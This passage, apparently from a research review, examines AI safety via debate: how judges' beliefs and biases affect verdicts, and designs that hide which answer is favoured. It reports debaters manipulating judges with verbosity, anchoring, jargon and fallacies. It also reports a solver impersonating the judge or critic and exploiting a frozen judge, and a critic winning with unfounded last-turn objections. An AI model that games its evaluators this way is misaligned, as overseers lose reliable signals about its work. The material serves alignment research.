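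Belief bias does more damage than a prior alone. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of a wrong answer, and arguments that are right 90% of the time point against it. A judge who weighs them properly divides the odds of 4 to 1 by nine, ends up 31% sure, and rejects the answer. If the judge discounts unwelcome arguments so much that they only divide the odds by three, the judge stays 57% sure and chooses the wrong answer.

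Irving and colleagues thought that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' abilities would limit debate in practice. They didn't know whether people reach that level, and suggested five remedies in case they don't:

1. Let several randomly chosen judges vote.
2. Give more weight to better judges. Trainers could identify them by comparing their verdicts with majority votes, or by testing them separately. Stanovich and West (1997), for instance, could partly predict belief bias from cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
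3. Change the instructions or the situation. Asking people what they know instead of what they believe can raise scores on science tests, though studies disagree on whether time pressure makes belief bias worse.
4. Find out which questions people can't judge reliably.
5. Train the judges, or let them improve with practice.

"AI Safety via Debate" predicts that skilled debaters will learn to influence the judge's beliefs. This would help debate if belief bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt it otherwise.

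### Mainstream and sceptical views of COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on a divisive subject, COVID-19. The researchers chose 68 judges from a survey of 650 people. Of these, 34 had mainstream views and 34 were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges called claims from a set of 121 true or false before and after three rounds of argument. One claim was that talking produces droplets that can hang in the air for eight to 14 minutes.

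In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts, while in the consultancies, one copy argued for a randomly chosen verdict. The copies could cite reliable websites and sources of misinformation. Judges could ask questions but couldn't look at the sources.

Debates raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while in consultancies it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debates also gave a stronger training signal. The true side won 70.1% of them, for a signal of 0.40. In consultancies, the paper's counts imply that judges sided with about 84% of the consultants who defended the truth and 63% of those who defended a falsehood, for a signal of 0.21.

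The researchers put the advantage of debate at 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics. These figures compare final accuracy in debates and consultancies. They don't measure how much each group improved during the debates:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

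Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. Its advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultants misled them more often. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct first answer, the judge ended with the correct answer only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics.

Even this difference between the groups is uncertain. The paper's text gives p = 0.2 for the sceptics' 4.7 points, meaning a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five if there were no real difference, but a graph's caption gives p < 0.01 for the same comparison. A separate test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judges' beliefs gave p = 0.13.

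Part of the ten-point overall gap may also come from differences in the judges. All 68 judges took part in the consultancies, but the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and reasoned well. These judges had also had practice. Their initial accuracy was only slightly higher, but people chosen for their reasoning may get more out of an argument.

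The sceptics were also nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges before hearing any argument, so their general views evidently had little bearing on most of the specific claims. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people with different outlooks than about people who start out wrong.

The researchers repeated the test with AI judges, which were copies of GPT-4o given the background and beliefs of human participants. These judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the judge's beliefs and 77.3% when they didn't, so knowing those beliefs didn't help the false side. But the judges agreed with the people they imitated in only 66.1% of debates, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4o without a persona. They are therefore poor stand-ins for people with opinions, and they may also have known some of the facts from training.

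AI judges, without human judges, also assessed about 180 climate claims. Consultants who were right raised the judges' accuracy and consultants who were wrong lowered it sharply, while debates gave steadier results. Of these claims, 146 were true and 37 were false, so a judge who called every claim true would have been right about 80% of the time.

### People with mistaken beliefs about technology

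Carro and colleagues studied mistaken beliefs more directly. Their experiments involved 507 people in total and covered developments that many people know little about, such as mirror molecules and 3D-printed organs. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has built a reliable one. If too many people in an experiment held the same belief, the researchers randomly removed some of their responses. This balanced the groups only approximately, leaving 48 people with the right belief and 32 with the wrong one in the consultancy experiment.

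Participants then chose between two more specific statements and said how confident they were. One pair was about US policy in the 1970s. Either the country had banned supersonic passenger flights, or it had paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Each person then either read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one consultant, and chose again.

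In the main debate experiment, with 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges with the right general belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% among those with the wrong general belief. In the consultancy experiment, with 80 people, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

These groups are small. The debate moved 19 people from the wrong answer to the right one and four the other way, a split that on its own gives a p-value of about 0.003. Because running more tests makes a chance finding more likely, the team applied a correction, which raised the p-value to 0.028. For people with the wrong belief, the same correction raised it from about 0.007 to 0.163, which is not statistically significant but doesn't suggest that debate failed to help them.

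A more serious problem is that the debate group started at 41.3%, while the other experiments started at about 50%. If the low start was partly bad luck, some of the rise was only a return to normal. The final 57.6% is also not clearly better than chance, given the number of participants.

Two further experiments help here, because their participants read the same kind of debate and chose again before discussing it with anyone. Accuracy rose by 11 points in one and four in the other, and neither rise was significant after correction. Combining the three experiments gives a steadier estimate:

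| General belief | People | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Training signal after the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 181 | 65% | 70% | 0.40 |
| Wrong | 143 | 28% | 44% | −0.12 |
| All | 324 | 48% | 59% | 0.17 |

The signal was positive for judges overall, but among those who began with the wrong belief, the true side still lost more often than it won. Debate moved their signal most of the way from −0.44 to zero, though the final figure is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly −0.28 to 0.04.

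If these averages held elsewhere, randomly chosen judges would give a positive signal unless more than about 77% of them shared the mistaken belief. This gives a trainer some protection when opinion is divided, but training could still reward the false side on a question that almost everybody gets wrong.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original question before the debate. Neither the rise nor the final figure was statistically convincing, so it is unclear whether people changed their general belief or only their answer on the point debated.

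### AI judges with instilled beliefs

AI judges gained less. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold a right or wrong general belief. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when it had the right belief, but its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had the wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the wrong belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, but the true side still lost about four out of five debates.

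It is hard to tell how much these results show about what the model believed. The model had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may have found the arguments weak, or may just have been answering from the assigned point of view.

The researchers suspect that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models without instilled beliefs probably knew many of the facts already, which left debate little to add. If so, we can't infer from these results how an AI judge would do on questions where it doesn't know the facts.

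### Several judges instead of one

The first remedy proposed in 2018 was a majority vote. Carro and colleagues tested it by grouping verdicts they had already collected into 72 sets of three, each from people who had read the same debate. Majority verdicts improved from 43.1% correct before the debates to 62.5% after them. Giving more confident judges more weight produced an improvement from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both improvements were significant, but because they came from the same verdicts, they don't independently confirm that debate works.

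A majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the judges already have. It cancels errors that differ from judge to judge, but not a misconception that most of them share. If three independent judges are each right 59% of the time, as in the combined figures above, the majority is right 63% of the time. If each is right 44% of the time, the majority is right 41% of the time. The study's groups showed the same pattern. After the debates, groups reached the right verdict 83.3% of the time when most members had the right general belief, and 41.7% of the time when most had the wrong one.

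Discussion did little to improve accuracy. In one experiment, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, each person talked with two AI models that defended opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

Discussion can make panels of AI judges less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges who were right gave up the right answer 25.8% of the time, while outvoted judges who were wrong adopted it only 17.7% of the time. When the researchers required the panels to agree, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

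Panels that combined different models and personas did better. With seven judges, discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers varied the models and the personas together, so the experiment doesn't show which made the difference. Increasing the panels from three judges to seven did not significantly change accuracy.

The study is also relevant to Irving and colleagues' fourth remedy, finding out which questions people can't judge. Across two of the debate experiments, people were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. A trainer could use only these confident verdicts, but they made up just 27.6% of the total. This wouldn't be safe in consultancy, where confidence rose most and accuracy didn't improve.

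### Leanings that the debate itself creates

A judge who starts without an opinion can still be swayed by something other than the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways:

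- Anchoring repeated information from early in the debate, to which people tend to give too much weight.
- Verbosity made the speeches longer and added a supporting reason.
- Fallacies put faulty reasoning into the argument, such as a false choice between two options.
- Jargon added technical or legal language that contributed nothing to the case.

Each manipulation sometimes helped the side with the truth and sometimes the other side. This produced 64 manipulated debates, and the team added four unmanipulated ones. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for identifying the culprit.

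Overall, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The separate estimates were 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None of these was statistically significant, because relatively few people judged each kind. The study gives fairly good evidence that the techniques work on average, but it can't show that any particular one does, or which works best.

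A technique that raises a debater's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points adds 0.086 to its expected reward, whether the debater is defending the truth or a falsehood, so training would teach both debaters to use it. If they used it equally well, its effects on the verdict might roughly cancel out, but the judge would have to get through more padding and bad reasoning.

The 8.6-point figure probably overstates what an ordinary debater would gain from writing this way. Before showing the debates to people, Liu and colleagues tried them on six AI judges. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of these judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Otherwise they regenerated it. Every manipulation that people saw had therefore already worked on at least one AI judge. This isn't unrealistic for a debater trained against an AI judge, since training also selects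 whatever works, but the result doesn't show how often such techniques would emerge.

The opponent was also at a disadvantage because the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches. The other side never pointed out the fallacy or objected to the jargon, though a real opponent would have reason to. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. This suggests that exposing a technique might weaken it, but the researchers asked which side was manipulated only after the verdict, and people may have been readier to see tricks in arguments they had already rejected.

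Speaking order may have mattered more than any of the manipulations. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side with the truth spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But that side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had language models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other subjective questions before an AI judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker, who could answer the first and had the last word. These studies don't establish a general rule about who benefits, so it is still safest to have debaters make their statements simultaneously and to show the judge both orders.

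In the same experiments, some debaters could choose a side after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the answer they had given when asked neutrally. They tended to choose the side that suited the judge. The researchers told the actual judge to remain objective, so the experiment doesn't show whether this choice would have helped them win. It does illustrate one advantage of assigning sides in a yes/no debate, which is that debaters can't choose their answer to suit the judge, though they can still adapt their arguments.

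### Which opinions give way

How firmly a judge holds an opinion seems to matter a good deal. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* grouped the judges' answers by how confident they had been before the debate. Treating each group separately gives these training signals:

| Confidence before the debate | Right at first and still right afterwards | Wrong at first but right afterwards | Signal from judges who were right at first | Signal from judges who were wrong at first |
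|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 88% | 62% | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 40% to 70% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Above 70% | 87% | 33% | 0.74 | −0.33 |

Debate corrected most of the judges' tentative mistakes but only a third of their confident ones. Judges who started with the right answer seldom abandoned it, however confident they were. The figures for the least confident judges are rough because they may come from as few as 30 debates. Carro and colleagues also found that less confident people improved more, but the difference was only about four points and wasn't significant.

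Debate seems best at correcting a weakly held opinion about a specific fact, when one debater can supply information that the judge lacks. It is less reliable at correcting confident mistakes. Choosing judges with differing opinions can offset such mistakes, but not if nearly everybody is confidently wrong.

Debate may also leave a mistaken belief uncorrected if neither debater disputes it. Irving and colleagues noted that one debater may rely on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. The technology experiments avoided this problem because the false side had to argue from the mistaken general belief. If judges thought that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, the other side could cite Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976.

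In an ordinary debate about why the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, both debaters would assume the judge knew that Concorde existed. A judge who didn't believe such aircraft existed might reject a sound argument, and neither debater would know why. Letting judges ask questions, as in the COVID-19 experiment, would at least give them a chance to reveal the misunderstanding.

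## Hiding the favoured answer in open questions

A trainer can't easily erase a judge's opinions about vaccines or supersonic aircraft, but can control what the judge knows about where each answer came from. Yes/no debates do this by assigning sides at random, but they rule out replies such as "it depends". Several proposals in the 2020 discussion started by abramdemski, and some older ones by Irving and colleagues, are meant to keep the judge from having a favourite while still letting the debaters choose their own answers.

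A design that removes the preference for the first answer may still leave the expectation that both answers are good.

### Answering at the same time

Vojta Kovarik, another researcher in the thread, suggested having both debaters commit to an answer before seeing the other's, which would leave the judge no first answer to trust. As an alternative, he suggested letting the second debater repeat the first one's answer, with a draw as the default result. He expected either rule to give a poor training signal but thought the equilibria might be better.

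Demski objected that one network usually plays both sides, so the two answers will often be identical. This happens late in training because the network has settled on a good answer, but it can also happen early, when it has settled on a bad one.

Suppose a question has one true and one false answer, the network gives the true one with probability q, and the judge picks it 90% of the time when the answers differ. Identical answers score 0.5 each. The true answer then scores 0.5q + 0.9(1 − q) on average and the false one 0.1q + 0.5(1 − q). The difference is 0.4 whatever q is, so agreement doesn't weaken the training signal. But the answers differ in only 2q(1 − q) of the debates, which is half of them when q is 50%, 18% when q is 90% and about 2% when q is 99%. It is also about 2% when q is 1%, so a network that nearly always gives the false answer rarely has a debate that could correct it.

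Irving and colleagues warn that simultaneous statements may make the game noisier or harder to learn. Debaters who take turns can look for the best reply to the other's last statement, but when they speak at once, the best strategy may involve unpredictable choices, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Answering simultaneously removes only the preference for one side. It doesn't prevent habituation.

### Making the answers differ

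Rohin Shah, who was also in the thread, thought the problem of identical answers was easy to solve. If the debaters agree, the trainer can draw new answers or move on to another question. A person or an automated model can decide whether two answers are the same. If almost every pair matches, Shah said, training is probably finished.

Demski doubted the last point, since agreement isn't good evidence that an answer is right. Moving on to another question also prevents the network from learning from questions where its two answers match. Drawing new answers to the same question avoids this, but may take many attempts. With q at 99%, about one pair in 50 differs, and with q at 99.9%, about one in 500. The extra attempts use computing time but none of the judge's time, so they may be practical.

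Demski's deeper worry was that training would remove the variety that resampling depends on. Adding random noise to the network may not help, because the network can learn to ignore it. He gave three reasons why training might reduce variety even before the answers are good: the right answer may be too rare, most random changes make an answer much worse, and the network may not yet be able to defend the right answer when it comes up.

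One of Shah's two replies was importance sampling, a technique for estimating an average from samples that deliberately include extra rare cases. Suppose the network gives answer X 99% of the time and answer Y 1% of the time. The trainer can draw each half the time, then multiply the results for X by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and those for Y by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. In the long run, the weighted average is the same as ordinary sampling would give, but the trainer gets far more debates about Y. The trainer needs to know how likely the network was to give each answer, which a language model can calculate, and somebody or something has to come up with Y.

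His other reply was an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied answers that the trainer phases out during training. In the example with a signal of 0.4, if the bonus is a constant b times the entropy (a standard measure of variety, here using natural logarithms), the share of true answers settles at

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4/b)).

When b is 0.2, 88% of the answers are true, and when b is 0.1, 98% are true. Demski replied that he had forgotten the suggestion and that some version of it would probably work.

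The bonus would keep the network exploring. It also gives the judge a reason to keep reading, because 2% of answers are still wrong when b is 0.1, and in the earlier effort calculation checking was worth the effort when more than about 1.1% of answers were wrong. Phasing out the bonus removes those errors, and so removes the judge's reason to check.

Resampling until the answers conflict keeps the judge more attentive, because at least one answer in every debate is then wrong and the judge can't get used to approving both. But the judge may learn to recognise the network's usual kind of answer. If most of the unusual answers are poor, siding with the usual one is accurate on average but wrong on the questions that the network usually gets wrong, which are where training has most to correct.

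Demski saw a further danger in pushing the two answers apart without favouring either. If neither debater is allowed to settle on the best answer, both are probably lying. Resampling avoids this problem as long as the network is free to give its best answer in any single draw.

### Hiding who answered first

Demski also proposed keeping the original order but hiding it from the judge. One debater answers, the other sees that answer and chooses a different one, and the judge reads both. The winner gets the reward as usual. Demski thought this mostly solved his problem.

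The trainer can remove the obvious clues by shuffling the answers and having the debaters speak at the same time or in an order unrelated to who answered first. Debaters already speak simultaneously under the rules that Barnes and colleagues developed at OpenAI, partly because debates went worse when the dishonest debater set out the framework for a problem and the honest one could only attack it. Demski noted that these rules equalise the debaters' roles but don't stop a judge from trusting whoever got to choose an answer first.

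The debaters may reveal the order in which they answered. One of them could point out that its opponent's answer looks chosen to be close to its own. If the clue is convincing, an honest judge should take it into account.

How much that matters depends on how reliable the clue is. Suppose exactly one answer is right and the first answer is right 95% of the time. If the judge can't tell which came first, each has a 50% chance. If a clue identifies the first answer correctly 80% of the time, the answer that appears to be first is right with probability

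0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77%.

Arguments that are right 90% of the time can still overturn a judge's prior if it is below 90%, so a reward based on the verdict keeps its full signal of 0.8. If the clue is right more than about 94% of the time, the prior passes 90% and the signal disappears. Vague remarks about an opponent's style are therefore tolerable, but proof of which answer is favoured is not.

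Tools meant to make debate safer could help prove that a debater read its opponent's answer before choosing its own. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it works, because this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. Demski recognised that the first debater could use this access to show that its opponent had read its answer first. The cross-examination rule used by Barnes and colleagues might have a similar effect. It lets a debater put the same question to several copies of its opponent, taken from an earlier point in the debate, and quote any of the replies. To hide what it had done, a debater that answered second would need every copy to give the same false account of how it chose its answer.

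Debaters might also claim to have gone first. In the 2026 training runs by Kenton and colleagues, a solver with no critic learned to insert commentary that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this, and by 60%, almost all did. If both debaters claim to have answered first, the claims should cancel out, but a judge who believes only one of them will again favour one answer.

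If the judge can't tell which answer is favoured, this design removes the preference for one side. The second debater also has to disagree with the first, so the answers can't both be right if they truly conflict, and the judge gains as much from reading as in a balanced yes/no debate. As in a yes/no debate, though, one debater usually has to defend a falsehood.

### Paired games and the point handicap

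The two remedies from Irving and colleagues described earlier are to run each debate twice with the roles reversed and to give the first debater a handicap. Both are meant to cancel the effect of the order without hiding the order from the judge.

The paired version can cancel out the advantage of telling the truth along with the judge's preference, and this failure is easy to miss. For example, a judge might start out 95% sure of whichever answer comes first. Alice has the true answer and Bob a false one. When Alice goes first, the arguments usually support her, and the judge ends up 99% sure of her answer. When Bob goes first, the arguments usually go against him, but the judge is still 68% sure of his answer, so each debater wins once.

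Irving and colleagues avoid this by having the judge decide who did better overall, instead of adding up the wins. A judge who compares 99% with 68% will choose Alice. If arguments are right 90% of the time in each debate, this restores a signal of 0.4, the same as for simultaneous answers. It works only if the judge can remember two long debates and compare degrees of confidence.

The handicap also relies on degrees of confidence, but Irving and colleagues point out that the trainer can get these from ordinary verdicts if the verdicts are noisy enough compared with the advantage of going first. For example, if 99% of judges side with a well-supported first answer and 68% with a badly supported one, the trainer can require the first debater to win 80% of the votes. If every judge votes for the first answer in both cases, no threshold can separate the two answers.

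The trainer also has to keep raising the threshold as judges come to trust the first answers more. Neither remedy prevents habituation.

### Defending unrelated claims

Demski credited a more radical idea to Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, while warning that his own version might be simpler than the original and wouldn't do justice to Garrabrant's reasons for it. In this version, the two sides don't answer the same question at all. The trainer draws two claims, A and B, which may have nothing to do with each other. Four players form two teams:

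- One team has a player who defends A and a player who criticises the defence of B.
- The other team has a player who defends B and a player who criticises the defence of A.

The judge rewards the team that did better. Since the claims are different from the start, nobody has to force two answers to differ, and neither side gets to choose first among the answers to a shared question.

The players learn to defend and criticise claims, not to answer questions. To get an answer from the trained system, the user asks it to defend a claim about its own advice, such as "following the first suggestion in this defence is a good way to build a rocket". To defend that claim well, the system has to put a good suggestion first.

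Demski thought this resolved his problem completely. He also argued that it exposes a difficulty hidden in ordinary debates, where it may be unclear whether two answers conflict. If the question is about a large irrigation scheme, one debater may discuss the flow of water and the other who benefits economically. The judge must then compare two arguments with little in common, as in Garrabrant's version. Shah agreed that the comparison can be hard, but thought a shared question still makes it easier.

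That seems right, and the difference matters for training. If one team is assigned a truth that is easy to defend and the other a falsehood that is impossible to defend, the assignment may decide the verdict before the debate starts. Random assignment makes this fair in the long run, but each verdict is then weaker evidence of how well the teams argued. Swapping the claims and repeating the debate would reduce the noise but require more reading.

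Kosoy found the idea interesting but doubted that it solved the problem of a biased judge. Once the defenders are good, the judge may expect every defence to be sound and most criticisms to be quibbles. Each team has one defender and one critic, so this expectation favours neither team. But a judge who skips the criticisms has little to base a verdict on, and may judge by style or guess.

### A hidden coin and four agents

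Kosoy's own proposal came in the same comment as her warning about habituation. It combines Demski's hidden order with a separation between the agents that answer and the agents that argue:

1. The trainer flips a coin that makes one of two answering agents, A1 and A2, the proponent and the other the opponent. Both of them see the result, but nobody else does.
2. A1 and A2 each give an answer and then drop out.
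3. Two other agents, B1 and B2, debate the answers. B1 benefits when the judge prefers A1's answer, and B2 when the judge prefers A2's.
4. The judge gives a probability p1 that A1's answer is right and a probability p2 that A2's is.
5. The proponent's reward is the probability given to its own answer. The opponent's is minus the probability given to the proponent's answer. B1 receives p1 − p2, and B2 receives p2 − p1.

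In the holiday example, A1 might answer Alaska and A2 Bali. If the judge gives Alaska 0.7 and Bali 0.2, leaving 0.1 for somewhere else, the rewards are:

| Agent | If A1 is the proponent | If A2 is the proponent |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (Alaska) | p1 = 0.7 | −p2 = −0.2 |
| A2 (Bali) | −p1 = −0.7 | p2 = 0.2 |
| B1 | p1 − p2 = 0.5 | p1 − p2 = 0.5 |
| B2 | p2 − p1 = −0.5 | p2 − p1 = −0.5 |

The coin changes the rewards of the answering agents but not those of the debating agents, B1 and B2. B1 and B2 therefore have no reason to care who the proponent is, except that they can use it as an argument to the judge.

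The opponent's reward leaves out the score for its own answer, p2. If A2 earned p2, its best move would be to give the same good answer as A1, and B1 and B2 would have nothing to debate. Under Kosoy's rule, repeating Alaska gains A2 nothing, because Alaska then has no rival. A2 does better by finding the answer that casts most doubt on Alaska. If only one place can be the best and A2 names a destination that the judge scores at 0.5, Alaska can't score more than 0.5, and A2's reward rises from −0.7 to at least −0.5. The most damaging rival is usually the correct answer when the proponent is wrong, and it is the most plausible incorrect answer when the proponent is right.

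This incentive depends on the judge treating the answers as competitors. If the judge decides that Alaska and Bali would both make good holidays and scores each on its merits, p1 stays the same whatever A2 says. The opponent then learns nothing from its reward. The judge would need instructions to count at most one answer as right, which brings back the problem of deciding when two answers conflict.

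Keeping the coin flip secret keeps the judge neutral. If exactly one answer is right and the proponent gives it 95% of the time, then before the debate each answer has a 50% chance of being right, because either agent is equally likely to be the proponent. In effect, A1 and A2 write the two options for a yes/no debate, and B1 and B2 argue for sides they didn't choose. This meets one of the main objections to two-answer debates, that somebody has to supply the answers.

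Kosoy allows B1 and B2 to look inside each other, which preserves the protection against lies that Irving and colleagues wanted. This is harmless because neither knows the result of the coin flip. They must not look inside A1 and A2, whose activations may reveal the result. If A1 were the proponent, B1 could show the judge evidence of this, and the judge's prior for Alaska would rise from 50% to 95%. With arguments that are right 90% of the time, no rebuttal by B2 would then change the verdict.

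Keeping the activations private may not be enough if one network plays all four parts. B1 could work out what it would have answered as the proponent and tell the judge that it matches A1's answer. That is weaker evidence than a record of the coin flip, but it could be stronger than a remark about style. Separate networks would make this harder, but they would use more memory and the agents would be less evenly matched. Kosoy wrote only that the judge "ostensibly" remains unbiased.

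Graded rewards also discourage desperate tactics. Irving and colleagues observe that a losing Go player will start risky fights, because a narrow defeat is no better than a heavy one. A losing debater may take similar risks by trying to mislead the judge. Under Kosoy's rule, B2 still benefits from raising Bali's score from 0.2 to 0.3, so it has less reason to gamble on a trick that would probably backfire.

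Of all these designs, this one is the most direct attempt to address both expectations. The proponent's answers may become excellent, but the opponent's usually have to be wrong, so a judge who scores both highly will often be mistaken. However, the design doesn't force the judge to read the debates, and a judge who reads only half of them still halves the proponent's signal, as in the earlier habituation example.

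### What later experiments have tried

No published experiment appears to have tested the four-agent design, Garrabrant's teams or a hidden answer order. In most recent work, the judge knows each debater's role. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the proposer and critic write their speeches at the same time, but the judge still knows who proposed the answer.

Two negative results from Kenton and colleagues are relevant, though neither tests the judge's expectations. In one preliminary experiment, the judge compared two solutions to a mathematics problem from separate attempts by the same model, with neither going first. The solution the judge preferred earned 1 and the other 0. The researchers hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time. This happened because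 the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

Nobody argued about those solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how well simultaneous answers would work in a debate. But this judge couldn't learn to expect good answers and training still went wrong, so removing the judge's reason to favour one side doesn't ensure that the verdict depends on the truth.

The other result is that preliminary debates allowing draws, which Kovarik had suggested, did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. This is weak evidence about his proposal, because the debates were between a solver and a critic rather than between two debaters who had each chosen an answer.

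Researchers could test the effect of hiding the answer order fairly easily, without training any models. They could collect debates in which one system answers first and the other has to disagree, tell half the judges who went first, and compare how often each group accepts a false first answer. A third group could read debates in which the debaters are free to argue about the order, which would show whether it stays hidden.

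## Keeping judges attentive while debaters are trained

A judge who can't tell which answer is favoured still has to read the debate. Training needs far more debates than people can read, so an AI model gives most of the verdicts. Google DeepMind used an existing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge in its 2026 training run. Arnesen and colleagues first retrained their judge on human verdicts. Both judges then stayed the same while the debaters learned.

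A fixed model can be careless from the start, even though it can't get used to good answers. Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates from their 2024 experiments that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge reasoned badly, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw the judge missed. In two of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, the judge was inattentive and considered only part of the question.

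A model that learned from human verdicts also keeps people's biases, and the debaters have the whole of training to find them.

### Exploited judges and changed judges

A judge's verdicts can get worse during training even if the judge doesn't change. When DeepMind trained its solver without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights were frozen and it assessed each solution separately, so it couldn't have habituated as a person might. The solver must have learned to write in a way that made the judge check less.

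A trainer needs to know which of these is happening, because a rest or a bonus may help a person who has stopped reading but does nothing for a model with a fixed weakness. One way to find out is to save some debates from early in training and compare two judges on them, one who has judged throughout and one who is new. The percentages below are invented, and show how many false answers each judge catches:

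| | False answers from early in training | False answers from late in training |
|---|---|---|
| New judge | 90% | 60% |
| Judge who has judged throughout | 75% | 45% |

The new judge drops from 90% to 60% because the debaters' false answers have become harder to recognise or more effective at exploiting the judge. Both judges read the same debates, so the difference between 90% and 75% comes from the judge. A frozen model would score the same in both rows.

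### What training has done to AI judges

Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained a debater with eight billion parameters to win 67% of its debates against the average debater in their sample, and 82.5% against an earlier version of itself. It also learned to use more evidence from the text. Yet judge accuracy rose by only four points, so a debater can become much better at winning without making the judge much more accurate. The researchers assigned the answers, so the experiment couldn't test whether training would improve answers the debaters chose themselves.

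DeepMind's run did test this. Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth. It is closely related to the training signal. If the judge accepts a share A of the right solutions and a share B of the wrong ones, the signal is A − B, and

MCC = (A − B) × √[q(1 − q) / w(1 − w)],

where q is the share of solutions that are right and w is the share that the judge accepts. For example, suppose 75% of solutions are right. A judge who accepts 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones has a signal of 0.35 and an MCC of 0.44. If the judge later accepts 98% and 90%, the signal falls to 0.08 and the MCC to 0.18. Both reach zero together.

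The critic kept the MCC stable for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy by about two percentage points, which closed about 45% of the gap to training on the true answers. The judge could solve only 66.7% of the held-out problems alone, so it ended up overseeing a solver better than itself. Kenton and colleagues care more about accuracy staying near its peak than about the higher peak, because a trainer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

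They then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts worsened faster, but adding a third statement, in which the solver replied to the critic, made up for much of this. The solver became nearly as accurate as it had with the normal judge and two statements.

When trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver without a critic learned to exploit the judge sooner. Its ability to convince the judge also carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. If so, a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could affect answers to many others.

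A critic can exploit the judge too. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), which used easier mathematics problems. In that experiment, the critic learned to win with harsh but unfounded objections, and a weak judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

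Even so, the solver's accuracy kept rising. This is possible because the training signal depends on how much more often the judge accepts right solutions than wrong ones. Suppose 90% of solutions are right, and the judge accepts 20% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Only 27.5% of its verdicts are correct, but the signal is still 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. The danger is that the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, which would reduce the signal to zero.

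A fixed judge can also be hard to persuade of the truth. In a separate test, DeepMind rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues don't know whether the judge was too hard to sway or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

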